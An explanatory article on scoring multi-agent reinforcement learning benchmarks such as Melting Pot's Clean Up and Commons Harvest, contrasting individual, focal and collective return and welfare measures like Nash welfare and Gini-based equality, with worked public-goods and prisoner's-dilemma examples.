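# Collective versus individual return as evaluation metrics in multi-agent benchmarks

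## What does a multi-agent benchmark measure?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring systems on them. Most benchmarks test one system at a time, which makes the scoring rule fairly easy to choose. A multi-agent benchmark puts several systems into the same task, where each system's actions affect what the others can achieve. If their interests partly conflict, the designer has to decide whose success counts. The score might be what one participant gains for itself (its individual return) or what all participants gain together (the collective return), and the same system can score well on one and poorly on the other.

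The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects over that episode. The other agents in the game are its co-players. If an apple is worth 1 point and an agent picks 40 apples in an episode, its individual return is 40, regardless of what its co-players collect.

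During training, the agent plays repeatedly, with some randomness in its choices so that it tries actions it would otherwise skip. A learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions followed by more reward more likely. Actor-critic algorithms, which are used in many of the experiments on these games, keep a running estimate of how much reward should follow from the current situation. They make an action more likely when the outcome beats that estimate and less likely when it falls short. The procedure doesn't refer to cooperation or selfishness. If the reward counts only the agent's own apples, the agent learns to get apples, and to leave some for others only if that brings it more apples later.

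An agent's return is harder to interpret when several agents are learning in the same world. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard formal description, a Markov game, in which each of N players picks an action at every step and player *i* receives a reward that depends on the state of the world and all N actions. An agent can therefore act exactly as before and earn less because another player has learned to act differently.

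### Three kinds of game

In a shared-reward game, every player receives the same reward. The usual example is Overcooked, a research version of a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) write in *OvercookedV2* that a delivered dish rewards all players equally, whoever carried it. If each cook ends with a return of 100, the collective return is 200. Individual and collective return differ only by a constant factor, so they always rank teams the same way and the choice between them hardly matters.

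In zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, one player's gain is another's loss, so collective return is always zero and carries no information about how anyone played. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason why collective return could not serve as the common score for a suite that includes competitive games. People want to know which opponents a chess program beats, so for the competitive games in the first version of the suite, Leibo and colleagues computed Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses.

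Most situations of practical interest are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One kind is the social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Melting Pot*, a short announcement of the benchmark, give the example of road traffic. Each car has an incentive to get its own passenger home quickly, but if every car acts on that incentive, the result can be congestion that slows them all. Individual and collective return diverge in mixed-motive games, and no single score is the obvious one to use. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, held that no single number can adequately track such a system. They reported four: the total reward, how equally the players shared it, how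 late in the episode they were still collecting it, and how little time they spent knocked out of the game by one another.

Two papers can both report results on the Melting Pot suite and measure rather different things, because the kind of game depends on the reward rule as much as on the environment. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that communicate while they learn, takes four Melting Pot games and replaces the players' separate rewards with a global reward equal to their sum. The maps and movement rules stay the same, but players can no longer gain at one another's expense, so a high score is evidence of coordination rather than of how agents handle a conflict of interest.

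### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two mixed-motive games recur throughout this literature. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls both standard benchmarks for social dilemmas, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) runs its experiments in one of them, Clean Up.

Clean Up comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Players pick apples in an orchard, and each apple gives 1 point to whoever picks it. A nearby river fills with pollution at a steady rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a threshold they stop growing. In the original version, the river starts each episode just past that threshold, so no apples grow until somebody cleans it. Cleaning earns no points and works only at short range, so a player has to leave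 the orchard to do it and picks no apples in the meantime. The clean river is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it.

Agapiou and colleagues' version has seven players, and apples grow at the best rate when two of them clean at once. Suppose that two players clean for the whole episode while the other five pick 100 apples each. The collective return is 500, a good result for the group, but each cleaner's individual return is 0. Ranking players by individual return would put the cleaners last, even though there would be no apples without them.

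Perolat and colleagues introduced Commons Harvest, a game that tempts players to pick too many apples. Apples grow in patches, and a picked apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby. In Agapiou and colleagues' version, the probability per time step is as follows:

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
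| two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| one | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| none | 0 | never |

An episode in Perolat and colleagues' original game lasted 1,000 steps, so a patch with one apple left is nearly useless even though it can still regrow. A player alone on the map has no reason to take that last apple, except near the end of the episode. A player with others around does have a reason, because a co-player may take the apple first. Perolat and colleagues found that a single learner came close to the best sustainable harvest, whereas twelve learners, each maximizing its own return, went through a long period in which they stripped the map and collected less than half of what they had collected when acting at random.

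Clean Up and Commons Harvest both let players zap each other out of play temporarily, which gives them a way to punish others or guard a patch. Cooperating in Clean Up means giving up some reward to provide something for others, whereas in Commons Harvest it means refraining from an action that would earn reward. Learning restraint in Commons Harvest does not by itself teach an agent to work for others in Clean Up.

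Whether these games are social dilemmas needs checking, because cooperating in them takes a long course of behaviour rather than a single action. Hughes and colleagues define an N-player social dilemma by three conditions. Let R_c(k) be the average return of the cooperators when k players cooperate, and R_d(k) the average return of the defectors. First, universal cooperation must yield a higher return than universal defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0). Second, a cooperator must do better among cooperators than when defectors exploit it. Third, defecting must yield a higher return than cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many do (greed), or both.

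To test the definition, they controlled how many agents cooperated. In Clean Up, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them. In the harvest game, they stopped some agents from picking where apples were sparse. They then trained the agents, plotted the returns for different numbers of cooperators, and found the pattern of a dilemma in both games. This check is worth repeating whenever someone changes the rules or the map, because a small change in growth rates could make cleaning worthwhile for the agent that does it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a study of people playing Clean Up, repeats the check for its own version by comparing the rewards of players who clean and eat with those of players who only eat.

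### What trains an agent and what scores it

The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm is meant to increase, while the evaluation metric is the quantity that the benchmark reports afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because they can be the same, but they don't have to be. Agapiou and colleagues say of training that "anything goes" as long as nobody trains on the test.

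The cooking games in Agapiou and colleagues' suite show how a training objective can differ from an evaluation metric. Players earn the real reward only by delivering a finished dish to the counter, and beginners acting at random almost never do. Most earlier researchers had therefore added a "pseudoreward" during training, extra points for useful intermediate steps. The suite supports one tied to the cooking pot, which researchers should set to zero at test time. An agent that filled pots but never served a dish could do well on the training objective and score zero on the evaluation metric. The pseudoreward still seems useful, since Agapiou and colleagues trained their baseline agents without it and got very low scores, which they attributed to how hard it is for players to discover the whole recipe together by chance.

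The same separation applies to individual and collective return. A researcher can train every agent on the group's average return (prosocial training) and report each agent's own return, or train each agent on its own return and report the group's average. A claim that "collective return works better" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states whether collective return was the objective, the metric or both.

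### Self-play and unfamiliar partners

A score also depends on the other agents in the game. The simplest arrangement is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, or with the same group throughout, and the researcher reports how well that group does. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play, if it converges, reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They also note that it has produced superhuman play in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker.

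In cooperative games, the score that agents earn with their training partners can badly overstate how well they would do with new ones. Hu and colleagues give the example of a game with ten identical levers, in which two players choose separately and each gets 1 point if they pick the same lever. Agents that train together, known as self-play, settle on one lever and score 1.0. If one of them is paired with an agent from another training run, which has settled on its own lever, the expected score is 0.1. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, strangers should both choose it, since it is the only lever that stands out. Self-play never settles on that lever, because a trained pair scores slightly more with any of the other nine.

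The effect is just as strong in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one strong method, varying only the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play, where they play with their training partners, but 2.52 when paired with one another. They had developed private codes. For example, one agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read the hint as "play your second card". Shuffling the colour labels during training, which makes such codes harder to form, raised the agents' average score with one another to 15.32. The self-play score was almost unchanged at 23.93, so self-play alone would not have revealed the improvement.

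Overcooked shows a similar gap. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. Gessler and colleagues later measured 163 points in self-play and 59 between separately trained agents in a kitchen called Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, a simpler kitchen, the figures were 259 and 257.

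Private conventions only partly explain why agents score lower with new partners. A new partner may also stand in an odd place or put a plate on the wrong counter, leaving the agent in a situation it never saw in training. Gessler and colleagues tested this by starting training episodes from positions that had come up between mismatched agents, while each agent still trained only with itself. In Counter Circuit, the score for agents that had not trained together rose from 59 to 140. They conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the gap. That seems right for one kitchen, where the gap almost vanished, but a little strong for two others, where gaps of 44 and 71 points remained.

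Recent work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained self-play agents on many layouts of a simple foraging task. The agents coped with new layouts but did worse with new partners. An agent that also trained with varied partners scored about twice as much when both the layout and the partner were new, and the same approach earned the highest average return in Overcooked with 73 human players.

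All of these failures happened in shared-reward games, where agents have no reason to harm each other. In mixed-motive games, an unfamiliar agent may also put its own reward ahead of the group's. A group that learned to clean the river together may never have encountered a free rider, and its self-play score doesn't measure how it would perform if one joined.

Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot to address this gap. They compare the problem to that of a firm selling self-driving cars, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Agents train freely on a substrate, meaning a game's physical world and rules. The benchmark then mixes these focal agents with background agents they did not encounter in training, and each such combination is a scenario. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The main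 score is the average return of the focal agents alone. The background agents' return is a secondary measure, so a focal agent gets full credit for apples it collects by stripping the background agents' orchard.

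## How is each metric computed, and when do they disagree?

Every metric is computed from the same list of returns, one per player, but the metrics differ in which players they count and how they combine the returns. Researchers average over many episodes because agents act partly at random and a benchmark can change the co-players between episodes. Leibo and colleagues write R_i for the expected total reward of player *i*.

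Take a game with N players, of whom m are focal agents and the remaining N − m are background agents. The basic metrics are:

| Metric | Formula | Whose returns count |
|---|---|---|
| Individual return | R_i | one player's |
| Group per-capita return | sum of all N returns ÷ N | everyone's |
| Focal per-capita return | sum of the focal agents' returns ÷ m | the tested agents' |
| Background return | sum of the background agents' returns ÷ (N − m) | the benchmark's own agents' |

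Collective return is the sum of all N players' returns, and dividing it by N gives the average return per player. The two metrics rank groups of the same size identically. They can disagree when group sizes vary, because seven players can collect more in total than three but have a lower average.

Group per-capita return is a weighted average of focal and background return:

group per-capita return = [m × focal return + (N − m) × background return] ÷ N

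We can therefore calculate the group's return from focal and background return together, but not from focal return alone. Suppose one focal agent earns 20 alongside three background agents. If they also earn 20 each, the group mean is 20. If the focal agent's behaviour has cut their returns to 5 each, the group mean is 8.75, but focal return is still 20.

Focal return distinguishes a win from a loss even in a zero-sum game, where the total return is always zero. That is a good reason for Agapiou and colleagues to prefer it across a suite of more than 50 substrates, some of them zero-sum. This reason doesn't apply to Clean Up or Commons Harvest, where the total varies a great deal, so a designer who prefers focal return in those games needs a separate argument about what the metric encourages.

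### The three test modes

Resident scenarios usually test whether the focal majority's way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. Visitor scenarios often test whether a focal minority can learn the local conventions by observing the other agents.

In one resident scenario of Clean Up, from Agapiou and colleagues' suite, four focal agents share the game with three background agents that eat apples and never clean, so the focal agents have to do all the cleaning. A good solution is for all four to clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them. In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four altruists that spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the visitors do. The altruists rarely eat, so the group collects the most when the visitors stay in the orchard instead of helping to clean. An agent that never cleans does well in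 this scenario on both focal return and collective return, so the two metrics can agree even in a social dilemma.

How a benchmark fills the focal places also affects the result. Leibo and colleagues treat a set of trained agents as a population and draw an agent for each focal place independently. In Agapiou and colleagues' experiments, one agent could fill several places in the same episode. A team therefore can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up and two become full-time cleaners. If the benchmark draws four focal agents from the seven, with repeats allowed, the chance that it draws no cleaner is (5/7)^4, or about 26%. Leibo and colleagues designed the draw this way because they wanted generalists that take up whichever role the situation requires.

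The first version of Melting Pot also has a universalization mode, in which every player runs a copy of a single sampled policy. This tests what would happen if everyone behaved that way. There are no background agents, so every player is focal, and focal return and group per-capita return are equal. In Clean Up, seven copies of an agent that only cleans would collect no apples, and seven copies of an agent that only eats would soon run out of them, so an agent has to switch between the two jobs to score well.

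Leibo and colleagues included this mode mainly to diagnose failures. Researchers could easily train on it, since it needs no unfamiliar players, and it would then no longer test generalization. The mode exposed a problem in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, a game in which players have to keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent games, did well with their training partners and in the other scenarios but had low universalization scores. Some had learned specialised jobs that worked only if other players did the rest.

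### From returns to scores

A return of 50 may be excellent in one game and poor in another. To average across games, Leibo and colleagues convert focal per-capita returns into scores by min-max normalisation:

score = (return − lowest return) ÷ (highest return − lowest return)

The worst agent on a scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. To set sensible limits, Leibo and colleagues added an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" that trains directly on the test scenario to increase its own return. The agents under test are not allowed to train on the test scenario.

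These limits sometimes make scores misleadingly high. Agapiou and colleagues found that exploiters did no better than random agents in several scenarios, including the Clean Up scenario with three free riders. If no agent comes near the best possible return, a mediocre agent can still get a score close to 1. Agapiou and colleagues also found that the random agent's return was a large negative number in Coins, a two-player game in which mutual cooperation earns a large positive return and mutual defection earns roughly zero. This made every trained agent look good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random agent gets −100 and the best agent gets 2, an agent with a return of 0 has a score of 100/102, or about 0.98.

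The Melting Pot Contest, a 2023 competition in which teams submitted agents for four of the suite's games, scaled its scores using earlier results. In each scenario, the worst of the Melting Pot 2.0 baseline agents scores 0 and the best scores 1 (AIcrowd, 2023). A score above 1 means that the focal agents beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 means that they did worse than the worst one (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, *Beyond the high score*, 2025). Because the scale is relative to these baselines, a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that agents achieved half of the possible cooperation.

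The contest's final score averages the scenarios within each game and then averages the four games, so scenarios have unequal weights. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the 22 scenarios that teams could use during development, including nine for Clean Up and three for Allelopathic Harvest, a game about growing berries. Each Clean Up scenario therefore counts for 1/36 of the score and each Allelopathic Harvest scenario for 1/12. Twelve of the 22 are visitor scenarios, and they carry about 57% of the weight. The organisers used 51 other scenarios for the final ranking and varied the number of focal and background agents among them. The mix of modes can determine whether a cooperative or a selfish agent gets the higher focal score.

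### A worked example

The effect is easiest to check in a game with simple arithmetic. The example below is a version of the public goods game, a standard experiment in economics. It is invented for illustration and is not a Melting Pot substrate.

Four players each start with 10 points. Each player either puts all 10 into a common pot or keeps them. The game doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, including those who kept their points. A contribution of 10 becomes 20 and gives each player 5. The contributor therefore loses 5 points, while the other three gain 15 between them.

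Now compare two agents, C, which always contributes, and D, which never does. The background agents are either all contributors or all free riders, and they don't react to what the focal agents do. There is either one focal agent (a visitor) or three (residents). If a lone C joins three contributors, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and everyone gets 20. If a lone D joins them, the pot of 30 becomes 60, which gives 15 to each player, and D also keeps its own 10 and ends with 25. The full results are:

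| Scenario | Focal return, C | Focal return, D | Background return, C | Background return, D | Group mean, C | Group mean, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 focal agent, 3 contributors | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 1 focal agent, 3 free riders | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 3 focal agents, 1 contributor | 20 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 3 focal agents, 1 free rider | 15 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 17.5 | 10 |
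| Average | 15 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The group mean is higher with C in every scenario. Focal return is higher with D when there is one focal agent and higher with C when there are three, and over the four scenarios the agents tie at 15. A fifth scenario would break the tie, even though the agents would behave exactly as before. Repeating the scenario in which a visitor meets three contributors would put D ahead by 17 to 16, while repeating the one in which three residents meet a contributor would put C ahead by 16 to 15.

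The two agents differ most clearly in background return, at 20 against 10. In resident mode, three copies of D cut a lone contributor's return from 20 to 5, whereas a single D lowers each contributor's return by only 5. When Leibo and colleagues measured background return in Melting Pot, they left out the resident scenarios because those have too few background players for a good sample. The omission is understandable statistically, but in a game like this one it would remove the scenario in which selfish agents do the most harm to each background player.

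### When contributing raises focal return

The results in the table follow from a rule, which is likewise an illustration derived from the invented game and not a finding from the benchmark papers. Let each of N players hold e points, and let the game multiply the pot by r. If all m focal agents contribute instead of keeping their points, they add m × e to the pot. The game turns this into r × m × e and gives each player an equal share. Each focal agent has also given up e, so focal return changes by

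e × (r × m ÷ N − 1)

This is positive only if m is greater than N/r, which is 4/2 = 2 in the example. A lone focal agent therefore loses by contributing, two break even, and three gain.

When m = 1, focal return is individual return, and contributing raises it only if r is greater than N. When m = N, focal return is the group's per-capita return, and contributing raises it whenever r is greater than 1. For values of r between 1 and N, the game is a social dilemma, and whether contributing raises focal return depends on how many agents are focal. By contrast, when the focal agents contribute, the group's per-capita return changes by m × e × (r − 1) ÷ N, which is positive for any number of focal agents as long as r is greater than 1.

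The boundary between visitor and resident mode is half the players, which matches the rule's threshold of N/r only when r = 2. In a seven-player game where the pot doubles, N/r is 3.5, so three visitors would lose by contributing and four residents would gain. If the pot tripled, N/r would be about 2.3 and three visitors would gain too. If the pot were multiplied by 1.5, N/r would be about 4.7 and even four residents would lose. Whether focal return favours cooperation in a resident-mode scenario therefore also depends on r.

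The rule compares focal agents that all contribute with focal agents that all refuse, but an individual focal agent has a different incentive. If one of three resident Cs switches to D alongside a contributor, its own return rises from 20 to 25, while the focal mean falls from 20 to about 18.3. An agent that trains on its own return can therefore learn to lower focal per-capita return, which is a team score.

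The rule also assumes that background agents don't react to what the focal agents do, but some of Melting Pot's do. For example, one of the Clean Up bots described by Agapiou and colleagues cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. If the focal agents' contributions cause q more background agents to contribute, the condition becomes m + q > N/r. A lone visitor whose contribution causes two others to contribute then gains 5 from contributing instead of losing 5.

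Finally, every contribution in the invented game is equally useful, but in Clean Up a third cleaner may add nothing. If altruists have already done the cleaning, collective return can therefore be higher when another agent eats instead of cleaning.

Relative rank differs again, because a benchmark that counted how often an agent beat its co-players would favour D regardless of the mix of scenarios. If k players contribute, each player's share of the pot is 5k, so a contributor ends with 5k and a free rider with 5k + 10. D therefore always finishes 10 points ahead of every contributor in the same game. In the resident scenario with one contributor, the three Ds would each score 15 and the contributor 5, although all four players could have had 20 if all had contributed.

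### Totalling a group's result

A designer who decides to count everyone can combine the players' returns into one number in several ways. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) describes the standard ones from welfare economics. The utilitarian measure is the sum of the players' returns, the egalitarian measure is the lowest return, and Nash welfare is the product of the returns. Nash welfare is higher when the total is larger and, for a given total, when the players share it more equally.

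*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines Nash welfare as the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of the returns and ranks groups in the same order as the product. The geometric mean belongs to a family of averages that raise each return to a power p, take the mean and then undo the power. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary mean. The average approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Lowering p gives more weight to the players with the lowest returns.

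Perolat and colleagues also measure how equally players share their returns. Their equality measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

equality = 1 − (sum of the differences between players' returns) ÷ (2N × total return)

The sum runs over every pair of players and counts each pair twice. If everyone has the same return, all the differences are zero and equality is 1.

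Consider a group with returns of 10, 10, 10 and 10 and another with returns of 41, 1, 1 and 1:

| Measure | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 41, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 44 |
| Minimum | 10 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | about 2.5 |
| Equality | 1 | about 0.32 |

The last figure is 1 − 240/352, or about 0.32. The richest player differs from each of the other three by 40, which gives 240 when each pair is counted twice. The divisor is 2 × 4 × 44 = 352.

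Only the sum is higher for the group with one rich player. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. If the four players were robots owned by one firm, the firm might reasonably care only about the total, but if they acted for four different people, three of those people would have good reason to object.

The minimum depends only on the lowest return, so it is 10 both for returns of 10, 10, 10 and 10 and for returns of 10, 100, 100 and 100. Equality does not depend on how high the returns are, so four players with 1 point each get a perfect 1, while returns of 10, 10, 10 and 12 get about 0.96. It makes sense to report equality next to the sum, but an agent trained on equality alone could maximize it by giving every player the same low return.

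The lower end of the equality scale is also easy to misread. Leibo and colleagues, who apply the measure to background agents, say it is 0 when only one of them has a positive return, but their formula gives 1 divided by the number of agents. With four agents, a value of 0.25 means that one of them has all the positive return. They also replace negative returns with 0 first, so an agent that has lost 50 points counts the same as one that has earned nothing.

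Nash welfare is based on the product of the players' returns, so if one player's return is 0, Nash welfare is 0 no matter what the others earn. To avoid this, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) sets negative returns to 0, adds 1 to every return, takes the geometric mean and then subtracts 1. In one of its games, where players lose a point when they open a door for others, the paper first adds 5 to every return. With this adjustment, a five-agent Clean Up group with a collective return of 1,530 had a Nash welfare of 70, even though its poorest member earned nothing. The unadjusted geometric mean would have been 0.

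The order of averaging also matters. Suppose two agents take turns cleaning, so that in each episode one earns 20 and the other 0. The geometric mean within each episode is 0. If the researcher first averages each agent's return over many episodes, both agents have 10 and the geometric mean is 10. Mohamed and colleagues average over episodes first, so agents who share an unpleasant job over time score better than agents who always leave it to the same one. That seems right when the same agents keep meeting, but less convincing if each agent plays only once.

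### What final returns leave out

Two groups can behave very differently and still have identical returns, so Perolat and colleagues also measure when players collect their rewards and how much they fight.

Their sustainability measure is the average time step at which a player collects a reward, averaged over players. If players pick apples at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step episode, sustainability is about 500. If they pick all the apples at a steady rate within the first 200 steps, it is about 100. The measure does not depend on how many apples they pick, so players who each picked a single apple at step 900 would score 900. Their peace measure is the average number of players in the game at any moment, excluding those in a time-out after being zapped. With twelve players and no zapping, it is 12.

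These measures helped to explain how their twelve learners in Commons Harvest recovered after a long period of stripping the map of apples. Returns began to rise after about 1,500 training episodes. By then, agents had discovered that when apples were scarce, they could zap a rival and take the apples it would have picked. They later zapped one another even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while total reward and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. Each zap removed a player for 25 steps, so fewer players were picking at any time and the patches had a chance to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled zapping, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

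Much of the improvement in collective return came from agents forcing one another out of the orchard, though a reader who saw only the total might think they had learned restraint. In a further experiment, only one of the twelve agents could zap. It took over a territory, kept the others away, harvested sustainably inside it and collected more than they did. Inequality also rose on maps whose layout made it easier for players to shut others out. A high total, late harvesting, peace and equality are separate achievements, and combining them into one score would require deciding how much weight to give each.

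### Comparing one player's reward with another's

Adding returns assumes that a point means the same for every player. This is easy to accept in the standard version of Clean Up, where everyone gets 1 point per apple, but harder in Allelopathic Harvest. In Agapiou and colleagues' version of that game, sixteen players grow berries of different colours, and each gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Berries ripen fastest when one colour dominates the field, so the players do best by settling on a single colour, but they have different favourites.

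Suppose nine players prefer red berries and seven prefer green, and each will eat 100 berries whichever colour wins. A red field gives the red fans 200 points each and the green fans 100 each, for a total of 2,500. A green field totals 2,300. Doubling the green fans' rewards, to 4 points for a green berry and 2 for a red one, reverses the ranking, even though they still like green berries exactly twice as much as red ones. The red field now totals 3,200 and the green field 3,700.

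Doubling a player's rewards doubles the expected return of every policy, so the best policy for that player stays the same. Agapiou and colleagues' training method includes PopArt, which adjusts for the size of rewards so that the same settings work in games with very different reward scales. Reward scale is therefore partly a designer's convention, but it can determine which outcome has the higher total return across players.

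Nash welfare avoids this problem. Doubling one green fan's rewards doubles the product for both the red and green fields, and doubling them for all seven multiplies both products by 2^7. The product for the red field therefore remains four times that for the green field. The same holds for any positive multiplier, provided that all the returns are positive.

The same problem can affect judgements of how much selfish behaviour reduces welfare. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) studies the price of anarchy, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. In its two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the ratio based on summed payoffs from 1.5 to 1.625. The ratio based on Nash welfare stays at 2.25.

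The numbers fit a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. After the first player's payoffs are tripled, mutual cooperation totals 9 + 3 = 12, but the outcome where that player exploits the other totals 12 + 1 = 13. Changing only the units of one player's payoffs therefore makes exploitation the best outcome by total payoff.

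Nash welfare also has a drawback, because its ranking of outcomes can depend on where each player's zero lies. Suppose two players' returns are 4 and 4 in one outcome and 2 and 7 in another. The products are 16 and 14, so Nash welfare is higher for the first outcome. If the first player gets a fixed bonus of 10 in both outcomes, the returns become 14 and 4 or 12 and 7, the products become 56 and 84, and Nash welfare is higher for the second outcome. The sum is higher for the second outcome with or without the bonus, because the bonus adds the same amount to both totals.

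Endriss gives a general version of this trade-off for measures that treat all agents alike, rank an outcome higher if everyone prefers it, ignore agents whom the choice doesn't affect, and never rank an outcome lower because of a transfer that reduces inequality. Given some technical conditions, the sum is the only such measure whose rankings never change when individual players' zero points shift, and Nash welfare is the only one whose rankings never change when individual players' scales do. A designer who uses the sum therefore has to justify the units in which each player's return is measured, while one who uses Nash welfare has to justify each player's zero point.

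Shilov and colleagues set the zero at the outcome in which nobody obtains any resource, and assume that every other outcome is better for every player. This suits a game about picking apples, but works less well for games with large penalties, where an agent can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In the version of Commons Harvest used by Mohamed and colleagues, for example, a player loses 50 points when hit by another player's beam. Their practice of adding 1 to each return also means that their Nash welfare isn't completely independent of scale, although this makes little difference when every return is in the hundreds.

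The minimum and the equality measure also need comparable units, since rescaling one player's rewards can change who counts as the poorest. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents got 2 points per apple and the other three got 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others, so their returns were about twice as high. If each agent eats 100 apples, the returns are 100, 100, 100, 200 and 200, and equality is about 0.83 when calculated from returns but 1 when calculated from apples eaten.

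Min-max normalisation puts different scenarios on a common scale, but the benchmark applies it after averaging the players' returns within each scenario, so it doesn't solve this problem. If some focal agents in Allelopathic Harvest prefer one berry colour and some the other, their mean return still depends on how many points the designer gave each agent for its favourite berry.

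## What idea of cooperation does each metric reward?

Choosing a metric also means choosing a definition of a cooperative agent, and researchers hold two. Under the first, a cooperative agent gives weight to the welfare of everyone its actions affect, so collective return is the natural measure. Under the second, a cooperative agent pursues its own goals, or those of the person it works for, and is good at finding and securing arrangements that also benefit others. Individual return is then the measure, as long as the test offers no easier way to score well than making such arrangements.

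*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which sets out cooperation as a research field within AI, similarly distinguishes an individual perspective from a planner perspective. A researcher who takes the individual perspective tries to achieve one party's goals in a cooperative setting. One who takes the planner perspective tries to raise some notion of social welfare for a whole population, usually through policies and institutions. A benchmark that ranks agents by collective return therefore applies a planner's standard to individual participants, which may be right but needs an argument.

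### Weighing everyone's welfare

Perhaps the best argument comes from an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), although the paper doesn't use it to argue for any metric. Two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the service. An agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it made the lower choice, or 2 if the choices match. Users care only about the service's quality.

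If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and its partner's payoff falls to 6. The partner's best reply is 5, which gives it 9, and the same reasoning leads both agents to keep lowering their choices until they choose 0 and get 2 each. This is the game's only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff to reach it. Yet the agents' goals almost exactly match the users' goals, and adding more quality levels can make the match as close as one likes.

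When both agents choose the lowest quality, neither can gain by changing its choice alone, since raising its quality would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Both would therefore get full marks on a test of whether each agent earns the most it can, given what its partner does. The failure is clear from their collective return, which is 4, compared with 18 for two agents that choose 7. The argument for collective return is strongest where one organisation controls every agent. A firm that owns all the robots in a warehouse, for example, has little reason to care which robot earned the points.

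The main objection to collective return is that it can reward self-sacrifice that others exploit. Suppose the partner in the service game always chooses 0. If the agent chooses 7, it gets nothing and its partner gets 4. If it chooses 0, each gets 2. The total is 4 either way. In the public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, a lone contributor among three free riders ends with 5 points instead of the 10 it would have had by contributing nothing, but the group's total rises from 40 to 50.

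A benchmark with fixed co-players makes this generosity look safer than it is. Outside the test, other people can notice which agents always do the work and build agents that leave it to them. The generosity that gained the group 10 points would then encourage more free riding, which the benchmark cannot measure.

An agent that maximizes the total return may also neglect its user. If a used car is worth £6,000 to its owner and £10,000 to a buyer, a sale at any price in between produces a total gain of £4,000. An agent that bargains for the buyer but maximizes only the total gain therefore has no reason to prefer £7,000 to £9,900, even though the buyer would rather pay the lower price.

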